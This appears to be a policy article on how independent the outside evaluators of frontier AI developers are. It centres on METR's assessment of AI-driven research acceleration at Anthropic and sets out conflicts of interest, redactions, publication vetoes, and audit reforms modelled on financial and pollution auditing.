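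METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

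METR published that review on 5 November, together with its own estimate of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

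The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that were given different tests on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. METR said this result might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain.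 AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is a reasonable summary of an estimate with a very wide margin of error.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is credible, because competitors would want to know how Anthropic makes its research faster, but it applies to nearly all good evidence on the subject. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different figure from the same files.

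On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR influenced the statement. Anthropic had its own data, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about something this important. METR can take credit for telling the public that Anthropic's private report was less confident than the published one and that the threshold might have been crossed months earlier, which nobody without access could have done. There is no public evidence that METR's findings changed how Anthropic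 trains or releases its models. Even the November statement wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer definition, because Anthropic didn't attribute it to METR and declaring that a threshold has been met isn't a safeguard.

### Money, tokens and access

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it receives a benefit in kind: free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a billion output tokens would cost a paying customer $50,000. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as for testing the suppliers' models, so they do more than cover the cost of the tests, and losing them would hurt METR's other work.

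Evaluators' dependence on developers for access probably matters more than any dependence on their money. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. It carried out 12 in partnership with the developer, all on American models. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR also tests some American models after release without their developers' help, but it can't investigate internal models or staff practices that way. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers can worry that they will deny it access after a harsh report.

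Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so Gyges is right about authority. His point about staffing also has some force, because two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, at a company whose own researchers are unsure how to interpret their data.

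Gyges wrote in September, before METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own research speed. That contradiction is evidence that METR will publish findings its host would prefer to phrase differently. It is less clear what METR would do with a finding that threatened a launch or the share sale, because no such case has become public.

Donations can also create ties. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This old, indirect connection is weak evidence of bias today, but an accounting firm would have to consider whether to disclose a similar one.

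Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's need for access makes operational independence hard to achieve. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has far more staff than METR and could afford to lose the evaluation work, but it and Anthropic announced a business partnership in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator that does other significant business with the developer.

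### Control over what gets published

Confidentiality terms can matter as much as payment, and they have differed a great deal even for the same evaluator.

| Assessment | Developer's power over publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
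| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |
| AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini, August 2026 | Google received the results in confidence | No safety score published |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They say the company's feedback didn't change any of their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future.

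A company's veto over publication can do damage even if the company never uses it. Readers can't tell whether the company has blocked any reviews, and an evaluator who knows about the veto may soften its wording from the start. The November terms were better because METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Yet Anthropic removed much more under those terms than under the worse ones, perhaps partly because METR had seen far more and so had more confidential material to put in its report.

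Developers also want a say over when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days, then publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. AI assessors need a similar deadline, because without one a developer could keep a finding quiet until the model was obsolete. They also need a separate rule for findings that don't help an attacker. If an assessor concludes that a company skipped part of its safety framework, publishing that before the launch is not dangerous.

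### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Some evaluators have closer ties to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but one can also arise while someone is being considered for a post. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work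 at METR.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since someone who has never watched a large training run may not know which records to ask for. But evaluators would lose very little expertise by adopting the waiting period usually used in other professions. A former Anthropic employee can assess OpenAI or Google for a year or two before assessing Anthropic.

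Critics in politics and industry also complain that some evaluators are close to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider advanced AI a grave danger. An evaluator who already expects catastrophe might be too alarmed, just as one who is friends with developers might be too lenient. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, so a better protection is to have several evaluators with different outlooks examine the same evidence.

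Curi describes some alternatives. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and have fewer ties to the safety movement, but they depend on those clients for business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and learn trade secrets. According to Curi, some people think such reviews are unlikely because the competition is so fierce.

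### When the company picks its own auditor

Financial auditors have faced this conflict of interest for a century. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have risked losing the firm's income from both.

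Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent board members responsible for hiring the auditor. It also required members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms and can punish them. These changes reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

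Evaluators of frontier AI have much less support than financial auditors, who have agreed accounting rules to apply and whose listed clients can't choose to go without an audit. METR has neither advantage. A week after Anthropic announced its plans for METR, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight (Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors. That explains why somebody outside the company needs to see the evidence, but not why Anthropic should choose who that is.

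Reformers have proposed three main remedies, and AI developers could adopt all of them without a new law if they agreed among themselves:

- **A pooled fund.** Every developer pays into it according to its size, and the fund pays the evaluators, so no evaluator depends on one client.
- **Assignment by a third body.** An independent board decides which evaluator examines which developer, and on what subjects.
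- **An auditor of auditors.** A separate organisation repeats some of the work and checks for conflicts of interest.

The best evidence for assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a central fund, and having other people recheck some of their results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists made all three changes for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors of those factories were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

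Some of this would carry over to AI. Rechecking works well for benchmark scores, which someone else can reproduce, but less well for a judgement such as METR's 80%, on which two honest experts could differ. Even so, a second auditor could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and told the public whether METR's estimate was reasonable given that evidence. Random assignment is harder because frontier AI has few qualified auditors, whereas Gujarat had many. A pooled fund would do little for METR, which already refuses payment. METR needs a right of access that a developer can't withdraw after an unfavourable report, and assignment by a third party comes closest to providing one.

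More money would at least bring in more evaluators. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, would create a market for independent verification, much as financial auditing became its own profession. With more firms to choose from, developers could no longer claim that they couldn't find a qualified one. But a law that creates this market also needs to specify who chooses the auditor, because auditors may compete to be lenient if developers choose them.

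Someone also has to decide what evaluators look at. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed evaluation system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The Belfer study has this limitation too, because it counts only the kinds of hazards that developers' safety frameworks recognise. If a developer chooses assessors who all have the same specialty, it can end up with excellent reports on biological weapons and loss of control, and none on emotional dependence or discrimination, even if the assessors are independent.

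### What an audit card would disclose

Until someone changes who chooses the evaluators, readers can at least be told what the arrangements were. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard disclosure to go with every evaluation. It covers six features, and evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations for each. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such a disclosure might contain.

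| Feature | What the card asks for | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | About two and a half full-time staff, from an organisation with social ties to AI companies |
| What | The scope and goal, and when the result will be out of date | How far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | A trend in capability scores, about 15 interviews, internal data |
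| Access and resources | Access to the system, computing, time and funding | Eleven weeks, a private risk report, free tokens |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | No payment, access at Anthropic's invitation |
| Review and communication | Independent review, corrections and a plain summary | Notice of the redactions and which conclusions they affect |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports written by developers and outsiders from 2023 to 2025, rating how thoroughly each described features of its evaluation on a scale from 0 to 2. They did not judge how good the evaluations were. Reports averaged 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for procedure, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only three of the 20 gave any information about how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and that information was mostly about the people who had supplied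 human scores for comparison. No report specified when its results would stop being valid.

METR's three reports in that sample all scored zero on integrity, as did the three from government institutes. METR's 2026 reports are much better because they include statements about payment and redactions. Rules and guidelines had the same gap. Of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two for disclosures about access. Casper, who led the Belfer study, also worked on audit cards, so the two projects aren't independent evidence of a problem, though they measure different things.

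Ten experts whom the researchers interviewed said this matters more as the field grows, because people now judge evaluators informally, by reputation. That works when everyone knows everyone, but it will work badly once dozens of new firms are offering audits to companies that need one by a legal deadline.

Cards take time to fill in, which is a burden for a small team with a few days to test a model, and readers have to trust that the answers are true. Cards also can't reveal an assessment that a developer has vetoed, because the card would go unpublished along with the report. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when results never appear. Evaluators and developers could likewise announce each assessment before it begins, with its subject, its terms and the date the findings are due.
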